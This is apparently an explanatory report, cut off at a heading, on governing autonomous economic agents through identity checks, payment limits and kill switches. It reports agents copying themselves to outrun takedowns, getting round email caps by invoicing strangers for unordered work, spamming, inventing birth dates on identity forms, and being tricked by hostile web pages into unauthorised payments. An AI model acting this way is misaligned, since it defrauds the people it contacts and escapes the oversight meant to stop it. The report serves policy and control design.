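# Governing autonomous economic agents: identity checks, payment and platform controls, and kill switches

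## What an autonomous economic agent is and what it depends on

An autonomous economic agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that earns, holds or spends money and decides how to do so without a person approving each step. Most combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with software that can browse websites, run code and send payments. Some shop with their owner's card, while others use their own money to rent the computers they run on. Governing these agents means deciding who may run one, what it may buy, and how to stop it if it does harm. The available tools are identity checks, payment restrictions, the terms that cloud, model and marketplace companies set for customers, and kill switches (ways prepared in advance to stop a system quickly).

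Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source template for an agent that must pay for its own server. The developer Sigil Wen announced it in February 2026. The person who starts the agent supplies a name and an opening instruction. The program then creates a wallet, which is software holding the secret keys that let anyone who has them spend the agent's cryptocurrency. It uses the wallet to sign up for computing and access to a language model, then runs in a loop. The model receives the agent's balance and recent history and picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result feeds into the next round. Between rounds, a scheduled task checks the balance. As money runs short, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential work, then cuts its use of the model to a minimum while it looks for income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent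 can also rent a second server, send money to a new wallet and start a copy of itself there.

The agent rents servers and buys access to models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI through a service called Conway Cloud. Conway Cloud takes payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens, usually issued by a private company, that are meant to track the value of a currency such as the dollar. It does not ask buyers to identify themselves. A bank would have to, because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are before serving them and to monitor them afterwards. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, pointed out that payment software, agent wallets and the wake-up loop already existed, and that Conway's new step was to combine them under the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running or stop. Christopher also noted that nobody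 had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale.

Conway Research advertises the result as "sovereign", which overstates it. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the underlying models belong to large centralised companies. If the model company cuts off access, or Conway Cloud switches off the server, the agent stops even if it has money left. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats this confusion as common. It separates intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on perception and learning instead of a fixed script, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running when someone tries to interfere. A wallet adds neither kind of autonomy. It removes the human approval step from a payment, which a program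 connected to an ordinary bank can also do.

### From automated payments to self-sovereign agents

An autonomous economic agent must have some choice about how to earn or spend. A standing order that pays the rent on the first of the month is only an automated payment, because its owner has fixed the payee, the amount and the date. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) puts bots that trade on blockchains in much the same class, since they execute code or a strategy and do not reason about open-ended tasks. Gong would still include a simple script in the study of agent finance if it can move assets, so that field is broader than the term "autonomous economic agent".

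A delegated agent is given a goal and a budget and works out what to purchase. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes AI systems that find products, negotiate purchases and execute payments on behalf of users. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, who is answerable for what it does. Principals differ in how much of the decision they delegate. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* lists options for banks that include a service in which the customer confirms payment and one in which the agent pays unaided within limits on amount, category or geography. This report does not count an agent as autonomous if it waits for confirmation every time. An agent with standing limits acts under its principal's identity, and the customer may prove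 who they are only once, at set-up. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that from then on the agent determines what to buy and triggers the payment.

A self-funding agent has income that covers the cost of running it, so it can continue without its principal's money. A self-sovereign agent can also move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily stop it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the self-sovereign agent by four properties:

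- Operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can migrate, copy or restart itself on other machines, which makes shutdown by any single actor difficult in practice.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

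In this definition, an agent adapts by changing its methods. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer's goal, such as steady income, stays fixed and that the model is following instructions. The definition does not require the agent to be conscious.

The same paper arranges the properties into four levels. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies accounts, computing power and a means of payment. The agent may carry out long and complicated tasks, but the sponsor can shut the agent down by stopping its process or revoking its credentials.

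An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and meets a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C, \qquad C = I + T + S + F + W$$

Over a given period, such as a week, expected revenue $R$ must at least equal operating cost $C$. Operating cost is the sum of inference ($I$, running the model), outside tools ($T$), cloud servers and storage ($S$), transaction fees ($F$), and retries ($W$, the money wasted on failed attempts). Qu and colleagues cite a MiniMax model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running it around the clock would cost about $168 a week, plus any server, tool, fee and retry costs not included in that figure.

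The condition concerns an average, so an agent with erratic income can have an expected surplus for the year and still run out of money in a bad week. In practice, such an agent needs a reserve. A large balance does not prove that an agent is self-funding, since the money may have been a gift.

A Level 2 agent still faces a chokepoint, a service that many transactions must pass through and whose operator can refuse them. The agent runs on a particular host or through an account that requires identification, and whoever controls that host or account can disable it regardless of its balance. At Level 3 the agent gets round this by treating every server as disposable. It rents new ones, transfers its keys, instructions and memory, and resumes without human help. A takedown, the removal of one running copy by a host, platform or authority, no longer finishes the agent, and survival turns on speed:

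$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which new copies successfully start running, and the right side is the rate at which others remove them. If ten copies start each week, the population grows when hosts remove six a week and shrinks towards zero when they keep removing twelve. The two conditions are linked because every copy needs a server and some starting money, so an agent that barely breaks even cannot afford to multiply quickly.

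A Level 4 agent can also adapt. It monitors its profits and bans, proposes changes to its own code or strategy, tests and deploys them, and reverses the ones that make things worse. This matters most after a platform has changed its rules to keep the agent out. Qu and colleagues reserve "fully self-sovereign" for Level 4. But for anyone trying to stop an agent, the important change comes at Level 3, so "self-sovereign" below refers to both levels.

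### What an agent needs from others

An agent can be independent in this sense and still buy nearly everything it needs from others. It needs a model, and most agents reach one through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program requests a service from another. The company that runs the model can refuse the requests or close the account behind them. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control, because anyone can download the model's files and run them on their own machines. The best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, but an agent that switches to one has to find more computing power.

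Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain itself. But agents' payments to each other and to websites run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, according to Allen and colleagues, and the two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can and do freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. An agent may therefore be unable to spend its tokens even though nobody can take away its keys.

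An agent also depends on accounts and customers. A freelance marketplace, social network or email service may require a telephone number or an identity document to open an account. Two newer kinds of check target agents in particular. Know your agent (KYA) checks establish who runs the software, what it may do, and how its authority can be withdrawn. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that a human being is behind an account, without necessarily identifying that person.

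| What the agent needs | Who usually supplies it | Tools that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A model company, through an API, or downloaded open-weight files | The company's terms and account closures; little once the agent has the files |
| Computing | Cloud companies and smaller hosts | KYC for cloud customers, hosting terms, takedowns |
| Money and a way to pay | Banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers, exchanges | KYC, spending limits, frozen accounts or tokens |
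| Accounts | Marketplaces, social networks, email and domain services | KYA, proof of personhood, suspension |
| Customers | People, companies and other agents | Marketplace rules, KYA checks before a sale |

A kill switch is harder to place in one row because it may act on the agent's own software, the model or the server, depending on who controls it.

In a February 2026 case reported by Roland Bewick, a bitcoin developer, an agent named Molty21 rented a server, bought model credits and set up a second agent on the server, paying in bitcoin and with no human intervention. Bewick said that a bitcoin wallet and a language model are enough to start with, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*. That is true only while someone is willing to sell the agent everything else it needs. The server company and the credit seller could each have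 refused the purchase, and Bewick could have switched off both agents.

The effect of refusing to serve an agent depends on what alternatives it has. An agent can replace a bank with a wallet, a commercial model with an open-weight one, and a strict host with a lax one. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents become but cannot rule them out. That seems right, but each substitution adds some cost, and an agent near break-even can absorb little of it.

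### Four example agents

The tools act very differently on the following four agents, which are invented.

- Agent A is a shopping assistant. It spends an identified person's money, through that person's bank or card and within limits the person has set. It is a delegated agent at Level 1.
- Agent B is self-funding. It sells services online, keeps the proceeds in its own wallet, rents one server and calls a commercial model through an API. Its maker is known and reachable. It sits at Level 2.
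- Agent C is Agent B after its maker has died or left. The software, the server and the wallet are the same.
- Agent D is a set of copies running an open-weight model on several hosts, with no owner. It sits at Level 3, or at Level 4 if it can also rewrite its own methods.

The developer's control over Agent B depends on how the agent's wallet is set up. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet, which the developer can drain to halt the agents that draw on it, and independent wallets, which give the developer neither control nor income. In an intermediate arrangement, an agent keeps a private wallet and passes part of any surplus to its developer. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, which would make control slightly easier because the developer would have a reason to stay in contact with the agent.

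Agent C comes from *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their principals, which Hu and Fangting call feral. The software does not detect the principal's death, so the wallet still pays and the loop still runs, but nobody watches for drift or corrects it. Bankruptcy may not end the agent either, because a stranger's deposit can restart it years later. Hu and Fangting's agents run on blockchain infrastructure that has no off switch, whereas Agent C rents an ordinary server, so its host can still stop it. However, there is no longer a principal for a court to fine or a victim to sue.

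Agent D is the furthest from anything observed, though parts of it exist. Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, runs agents that hold wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and breed successors. There is less evidence from outside such purpose-built settings. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could rent cloud servers and write self-propagating programs but could not complete the whole sequence of steps. Identity verification was a particular obstacle. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026, but said that AI systems had already broken out of containment and broken into other people's computers.

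### Why limit such agents, and why build them

Fraud is the clearest reason to limit these agents. An agent that optimises for revenue may turn to spam or phishing if they earn more than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Some developers intend fraud from the start. The security company Symantec caught an agent that hijacked exposed AI systems, stole credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reported that the agent's instructions allowed 100,000 steps without human approval and that the victims paid for the computing. Theft makes the break-even condition much easier to meet because someone else pays the operating costs.

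A subtler worry is that an agent may cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised it in his July 2026 speech *Growth and regulation*. The law normally makes a principal responsible for an agent that keeps to its remit, and the agent responsible when it goes further. This has traditionally depended on the agent being a human or a company, as Bailey explained in remarks quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, but software is neither. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a partial answer: after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, a company that deploys one can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument would apply to the principal of Agent A and the maker of Agent B, but there is nobody behind Agent D to hold responsible.

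Loss of control is the most speculative of the three concerns and potentially the largest. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a hypothesised case in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is difficult at best. Buterin raised a related objection to the *Automaton*, arguing that building agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI is a step in the wrong direction even when they work as designed.

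The attractions are more everyday. Gong expects agents to lower the cost of finding digital services, agreeing terms and paying for small tasks. Allen and colleagues point to micropayments, which failed on the early web largely because people disliked deciding whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make that decision thousands of times under a policy that its user sets once. *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats financial autonomy as essential because agents without it remain dependent on human sponsors. Autonomy also appeals to developers, because an agent that relies on no single platform is less exposed to a suspended account or a change of policy. Others are simply curious. Christopher shared much of Buterin's scepticism but wanted more experiments like Conway's, in controlled settings.

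Agent A can provide most of the gains to buyers. Quick searches and tiny payments require a budget and permission to spend it, not an agent that can outlast its owner. Gong similarly concludes that the economic value comes from widening the set of actions people can safely delegate. The case for Agents B to D depends more on experiment and on protection from platforms. That protection is hard to separate from the danger, because an agent that can survive a mistaken suspension can also survive a justified one.

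## What agents have earned so far

Few agents have publicly broken even. In most 2026 trials, developers gave an agent money, tools and freedom to act, and it finished with less money than it started with. The most favourable case is an office vending business, which has customers nearby and people to stock the shelves.

### Bottleneck Labs and the cost of a day's work

In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the research group Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol a working iPhone app with 61 users, $350, a computer and an email address, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent found several ways to improve the app but reasoned that marketing was a better use of its time. Bot detectors then blocked it from Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors prevented it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It then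 set up a $99.50 campaign that paid 50 testers to try the app and encouraged them to buy it, so the business was paying for its own sales. It also emailed existing users repeatedly and changed the price six times, eventually making the app free.

Some of these obstacles were simply faults. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, and the agent's login to a second card service expired. Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not tested the bank's system properly, so the failure was partly due to the set-up.

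Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial that the group ran next. Each of seven leading models got $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address, a Stripe payments account, and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and sold nothing. The only payment was $5 that one agent paid itself.

An agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited public code. It emailed free reports to the code's owners until it hit its email provider's sending limit, then bought a subscription to a second mail service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. Stripe emails customers whenever a business issues an invoice, so the agent switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,350 for audits they hadn't ordered. An agent running Grok 4.5, which had been emailing job seekers about a CV-rewriting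 service, got around its own email limit the same way and issued another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after recipients complained, and voided all the invoices, which totaled $12,431.

etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) gives the exact costs: $2,833.35 for use of the models and $359.80 spent from the bank accounts. Spread over seven agents and three days, that comes to:

$$\frac{\$2{,}833.35 + \$359.80}{7 \times 3} = \frac{\$3{,}193.15}{21} \approx \$152 \text{ per agent per day}$$

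Each agent therefore needed about $152 a day in sales to cover its bills, including $135 for the model. The code auditor's cheapest audit cost $49, so it would have had to sell more than three of these a day. Bottleneck Labs paid the model bills separately, but if Agent B had to pay bills of this size from a $300 wallet, the money would last about two days.

The true figure for a busy agent is probably higher. The sum counts three full days for all seven agents, although Bottleneck Labs halted two of them early and nearly all of them were idle most of the time. The agent in the 24-hour trial took in 321 million tokens (the fragments of text by which model companies charge), more than the 274 million that all seven took in over three days. Bottleneck Labs put that agent's total loss at $447. Only $99.50 of that came out of the agent's cash, so the other $347 or so was presumably the model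 bill.

Switching to one MiniMax model, which Qu and colleagues say costs a dollar an hour, would cut the daily bill to about $41 if spending on purchases stayed the same. But these agents earned nothing, so they still would not have covered it.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

Conway Research's *Automaton* has to pay its own model bill, and it wakes up less often when money runs short. *The Fight for Web4* (Peaster and Christopher, 2026) explains that every scheduled wake-up uses the model, so an agent left running overnight can produce a large bill even if it finds no work.

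The template also includes written rules that the agent cannot edit. They forbid spam and scams, allow only "honest work that others voluntarily pay for", and require the agent to accept shutdown rather than harm anyone. Bottleneck's results suggest that agents will face pressure to break such rules, since its agents began spamming within three days even without any threat of being switched off. Conway Research's documentation does not record what any *Automaton* has earned. It includes a command that lets the maker add funds to the wallet, so an *Automaton* can keep running without being profitable.

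Far more evidence comes from iLands, a platform that the company PawLogic launched in July 2026. Users create an agent with a name, a personality and a memory, and the agent spends tokens whenever it thinks, writes or uses a tool. Tokens are the platform's own credits, and 1,000 buy about a dollar's worth of computing. Smith (2026), a journalist whom the agents had been emailing, reposted figures from the founder, Kaixin Tang. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average.

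That is 23 cents a day, less than a six-hundredth of the cost of a Bottleneck agent. Part of the difference comes from cheap models. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* describes its writer's agent, which picked a small DeepSeek model, a common choice on iLands among agents trying to make their tokens last. Subsidy explains some of the rest, since Tang says the company covers much of the computing cost.

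A single $25 job would keep an agent running for more than three months at 23 cents a day, but finding a customer is hard. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes over a dozen offers, received in three days, to do the writer's research for about $25 a time. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other proposals, including a fact-check for $20, descriptions of street-view images, and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. The philosopher Jeff Sebo counted about 40 emails in a week. Tang apologised to Sebo, said that neither the platform nor any person had directed the emails, and added an unsubscribe link.

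Some agents did find buyers. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* features a game adventure that sold for $20, a history of a railway tunnel for $25, a two-song licence for $100 and a $105 contract to make a business easier to find locally. The company chose these successes from more than 77,000 agents. Another agent, Pip, became briefly famous after it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI, to ask for work, and it earned $50 for an account of its own existence. SMARTmania reports that Shevlin commissioned the piece, while newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, citing iLands, says another user paid for it, a day after someone who had seen the email on X offered Pip a $20 job. Either way, the sale owed a lot to novelty, which 77,000 agents cannot all rely on.

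Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, reported on two agents that had earned little or nothing. Wren offered a local newspaper an article for $75. On 29 September, Wren recorded that it had earned nothing and had enough tokens for five more days. Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

iLands has not given an average, but there is a rough way to bound it. According to Inc. Russia, which summarised an article in *Nature*, Tang said that users still buy about 80% of the agents' tokens. Earnings, starting grants and everything else must fit into the remaining fifth. If average spending was still 230 tokens a day, the typical agent was earning less than five cents a day.

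An agent with no tokens enters a state called Deep Rest. It stops working but, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), keeps its history and assets and can resume when someone adds tokens. Tang counted only 173 agents in Deep Rest out of more than 27,000. This is weak evidence of success, because the starting grant lasts 13 to 43 days at the average rate of spending, and many of the agents were too new to have used it up.

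The number of active agents appears to have fallen after mid-October. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* gives more than 81,000 on 25 September, and Lider gives more than 90,000 in mid-October, but iLands' own count was 77,508 by 23 October. iLands counts only agents in normal or low-power mode, so thousands more must have left those modes than entered them. Empty balances are the obvious explanation, though deleted accounts would have the same effect.

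A smaller experiment in November 2026 came close to the situation of Agent C, whose maker has died or left. OhmyNews reports that a developer posting as Vechen told several leading models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and when its subscription would expire, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 sub-agents, which entered online contests for AI systems and won about $5 in 30 hours. The owner's subscription was still paying for the model, though Vechen presented it as an AI that no longer needed humans. The agent also ran on software that Vechen had written to let agents schedule their own work and change their own code.

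### Andon Labs' shops and online businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has done this longer than most. Its first shop was a vending operation in the offices of Anthropic, which saw it as a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. By August 2025 there were seven machines in various companies' offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

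Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the first machine lost money, gave staff steep discounts and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A year later, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson is not a neutral judge, but the improvement is believable because an office shop's regular customers already know it is there, so it needs very little advertising.

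The company then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. The rent is $7,500 a month, so Luna needs to earn about $250 a day for rent alone. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employs the staff. Its founders did not expect the shop to make a profit.

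Andon Labs' most informative test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Three models invented and ran 15 online businesses on Pion, the company's platform for autonomous companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting and email. It had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something customers could not get from a chatbot. Andon Labs also banned cold outreach, the main tactic of Bottleneck's agents.

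| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made most of the sales. Its highest-revenue business, which printed funeral programmes at short notice, took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, the largest loss of the 15.

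Andon Labs acknowledges that five businesses per model is too small a sample to rank the models. The trial also lasted only 77 hours. Few human founders would show a profit that soon, so these losses are weaker evidence against the agents than they look.

### Why finished work does not yet make a profit

Agents have become much better at paid work itself. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the same model that lost an average of $203 per business in Andon Labs' trial.

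The two results are compatible because the index begins after the hardest part of the business is over. Someone has already found the client, agreed the price and written the brief. An agent working for itself makes money on a job only if

$$q\,p > a + c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the client accepts the work, $p$ is the price, $a$ is the cost of finding the client and $c$ is the cost of computing and other supplies. The index measures something close to $q$ and leaves out the rest.

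GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів* reports that the models in the Andon Labs trial fulfilled all 12 paid orders. Their problem was the cost of finding buyers. Claude Fable 5.2 spent about $1,711 in total (its revenue plus its losses), much of it on advertising. That is $156 for each of its 11 sales, which brought in $63 on average.

Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, with the same prices and spending, its revenue would have been about $1,642, and it would have almost broken even before computing costs. This estimate is crude because more orders would also cost more to fulfil, but it fits Andon Labs' view that the models cannot yet run a profitable business but are getting close.

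Agents have had mixed results running simulated businesses. GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, ending a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing to real customers. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* covers a harder simulation from Princeton University, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days. The agent pays costs immediately but earns revenue later, and it has to guess what customers want from cancellations and complaints. Most models went broke, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. An agent can do each task well and still fail, because nobody tells it which tasks are worth doing.

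### What got in the agents' way

Other companies' controls also held the agents back, though most of those controls long predate AI agents.

| Case | Outside control | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | Bot detectors, logins for advertising accounts | It paid testers and emailed users |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Email limits, a blocked mail account | Two agents sent invoices instead, and Bottleneck Labs stopped them |
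| *Automaton* | An empty wallet | It stops unless someone adds money |
| iLands | An empty balance, unsubscribe links | It pauses until someone adds tokens |
| Luna's shop | A lease and permits | Humans signed the lease and helped with the permits |
| Andon Labs' online businesses | Identity documents, dates of birth, terms of service | Some agents asked for help, and one invented birth dates |
| HurumoAI | LinkedIn's ban on bots | The agents lost their accounts |
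| Running Unattended | Accounts that only a human could open, a $100 prepaid card | The owner opened the accounts and supplied the card |

HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed almost entirely with agents, had made no money by May 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). When Ratliff once joked about a company outing, the agents used up $30 in model credits planning it. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI with $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000. The AI had earned nothing by the end of its second day, which is too early to mean much, but it had found a similar AI business that still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

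For now, a lack of buyers limits self-funding agents more than any rule does. Bottleneck's seven agents sent thousands of emails and won no customers, and Andon Labs supplied the accounts that other agents struggled to open, so these results don't show that the agents would have prospered without the controls. The lack of buyers will matter less as models get better at selling, and it has never limited agents funded by sponsors or theft.

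The controls also differed in how easily an agent could get around them. When two of Bottleneck's agents hit a cap on email, they looked for another way to reach the same people and found one within the 72 hours. Demands for proof of identity were harder to avoid. Microsoft's advertising service blocked Claude Fable 5.2's account because the agent had no documents to verify, and all of its sales came through Google instead. A form that only asks for a date of birth is much weaker. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, though Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

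## Identity checks on customers, agents and people

Microsoft's demand for documents from Claude Fable 5.2 was a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check. Even the right documents would not have shown whether Microsoft's customer had authorised the agent to buy advertising, or how much the agent could spend. Establishing that takes a know-your-agent (KYA) check. An online forum may need neither check, only proof of personhood, which shows that a human being is behind an account.

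An agent or a person can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a malicious web page tricks Agent A, the shopping assistant, into buying gift cards for a stranger. The agent's owner is human and has passed the bank's KYC check, so only a check on what the agent may buy could stop the payment. A company's purchasing agent might pass KYC and KYA checks but fail a test that requires a person at the keyboard. Someone with a personhood credential but no passport can prove they are human but may still be unable to open a bank account.

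| Agent | KYC | KYA | Proof of personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shopping assistant) | Passes through its owner | Passes if the owner has recorded its limits | Passes if the site accepts agents that a person has sent |
| B (self-funding, known maker) | Passes if the maker signs up as the customer | Passes if the maker vouches for it | Passes on the same terms as Agent A |
| C (maker dead or gone) | Old records still look valid | Passes until the maker's authorisation expires | Passes until the maker's credential expires |
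| D (ownerless copies) | Fails without a false or borrowed identity | Fails, because nobody can authorise it | Fails unless a person rents it a credential |

### How a bank checks a customer

KYC comes from the rules against money laundering. A bank starts with identification, which means collecting the customer's details. In the United States, these must include at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number for each individual. The bank then verifies those details against independent evidence, such as a passport or a credit file. Many websites skip verification, so they may accept a birth date like the one Gemini 4 Neon made up.

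If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for its beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. The usual US threshold is 25% of the shares, counting indirect holdings. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has

$$0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.30$$

or 30% of the customer, and so counts as a beneficial owner even though the customer's own share register lists only the holding company. The bank must also record one person with significant responsibility for running the company, whether or not anyone reaches 25%. A business run entirely by software therefore can't open an ordinary US bank account without putting forward a human being, though that person may do nothing except lend a name.

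The last step is monitoring, in which the bank records what activity it expects, looks for departures from it, and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. Agents make this harder. Four hundred small payments overnight would normally suggest a stolen card, but they may be routine for an agent that buys data. Gong adds that one account may host several agents with different permissions, and one agent may act for several principals. A bank that knows only the account holder can't tell which agent made a payment, or whether that agent was allowed to make it.

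KYC also stops only those who approach a business that performs it. In conventional finance, as Gong notes, account opening and screening keep software from simply becoming a customer, but a wallet on a public blockchain can trade without either.

### What a check on the agent adds

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to individual running instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Their model was aircraft, where an identifier can single out one Boeing 747 and also lead an investigator to information about every other 747. Anyone dealing with an AI instance could look up its safety certifications, and would know whom to investigate after an incident or contact to shut it down. They thought the case was strongest for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people, as nearly every agent in the Bottleneck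 Labs and iLands trials did.

Gong's version of KYA has five checks:

| Check | What a business needs to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it | A lasting identifier, an operator record, the principal's name |
| Capability | What the agent is technically able to do | Model and software version, list of tools, test results |
| Authority | What the agent has permission to do | The principal's mandate, spending limits, approved suppliers, a way to revoke |
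| Provenance | How a particular action came about | The original instruction, data sources, tool calls, receipts |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, reverse its action or compensate a victim | A responsible human, a pause control, a dispute procedure, insurance |

Above all, Gong emphasizes the difference between capability and authority. An agent that can sign any transaction from its wallet may be authorized to spend only $20 a day with one supplier. Developers often confuse the two because giving an agent a private key or a card number grants both at once.

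The checks also need repeating. Unlike a bank's customer, who remains the same person, an agent can change in an afternoon if its operator replaces its model, adds tools or moves it to another supplier. The test results on file then describe the earlier system, even if the agent's name and spending limits haven't changed.

Registration alone does little to prove that an agent works or can be trusted. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets developers list agents in a public registry where others can leave feedback on them. Gong cites research by Xiong and colleagues, who found that many entries were placeholders with no working agent behind them. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classed the standard as a draft with limited use as of early 2026. Cheap registration also makes reputation easy to fake, because someone who owns twenty agents can have them leave good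 feedback on one another.

### How a credential ties an agent to its principal

A seller who has never met an agent needs some way to confirm that a principal stands behind it. Digital signatures provide one. Each party has a private key, which makes signatures, and a matching public key, with which anyone can check them. A purchase then works like this:

1. The principal proves their identity to an issuer, such as a bank, and the issuer links that identity to the principal's public key.
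2. The agent creates a key pair of its own.
3. The principal signs a credential that contains the agent's public key and sets out what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission ends.
4. The agent signs an order with its own key and attaches the credential.
5. The seller checks both signatures, compares the order with the limits, and asks the issuer whether the principal has withdrawn the credential.

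If both signatures are genuine and the principal has not withdrawn the credential, the seller should accept an order for item $x$ at price $p$ and time $t$ only if

$$x \in S, \qquad s + p \leq L, \qquad t < T$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted purchases, $s$ is what the agent has already spent, $L$ is its limit and $T$ is the expiry date. A seller can check the item and the date alone. It can't know $s$, because the agent may have been shopping elsewhere, so a limit on total spending works only if the bank, the wallet or the issuer keeps the count.

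*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build such a system from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The design uses one token for the user's identity, one for the agent's, and a delegation token that links the two and carries the agent's permissions. The agent never needs the user's password, and the user can revoke one agent's access without affecting anything else.

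Withdrawing a credential works only if sellers check for the withdrawal, and some won't. A short expiry period limits the resulting risk. Suppose a person has to renew an agent's credential every 30 days. If the principal dies at a random moment, the agent keeps its authority for 15 days on average and 30 at most. With a limit of $50 a day, it can spend at most $1,500 after the death. The protection disappears if the principal has automated the renewal, as a busy person would.

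A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. If a thief copies the key, or if Agent B copies itself to five servers with the key, a seller sees one agent in good standing. The credential also does not protect the agent from manipulation. Mao and colleagues point out that a financial agent is exposed to attacks on both language models and payment systems, so hostile text on a web page can cause an unauthorised transfer. When Agent A buys the stranger's gift cards, it signs the order with its real key. The limits in the credential then matter more than the identity, because a $50 cap applies whatever the web page says.

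### NIST's work and the Stop Rogue AI Act

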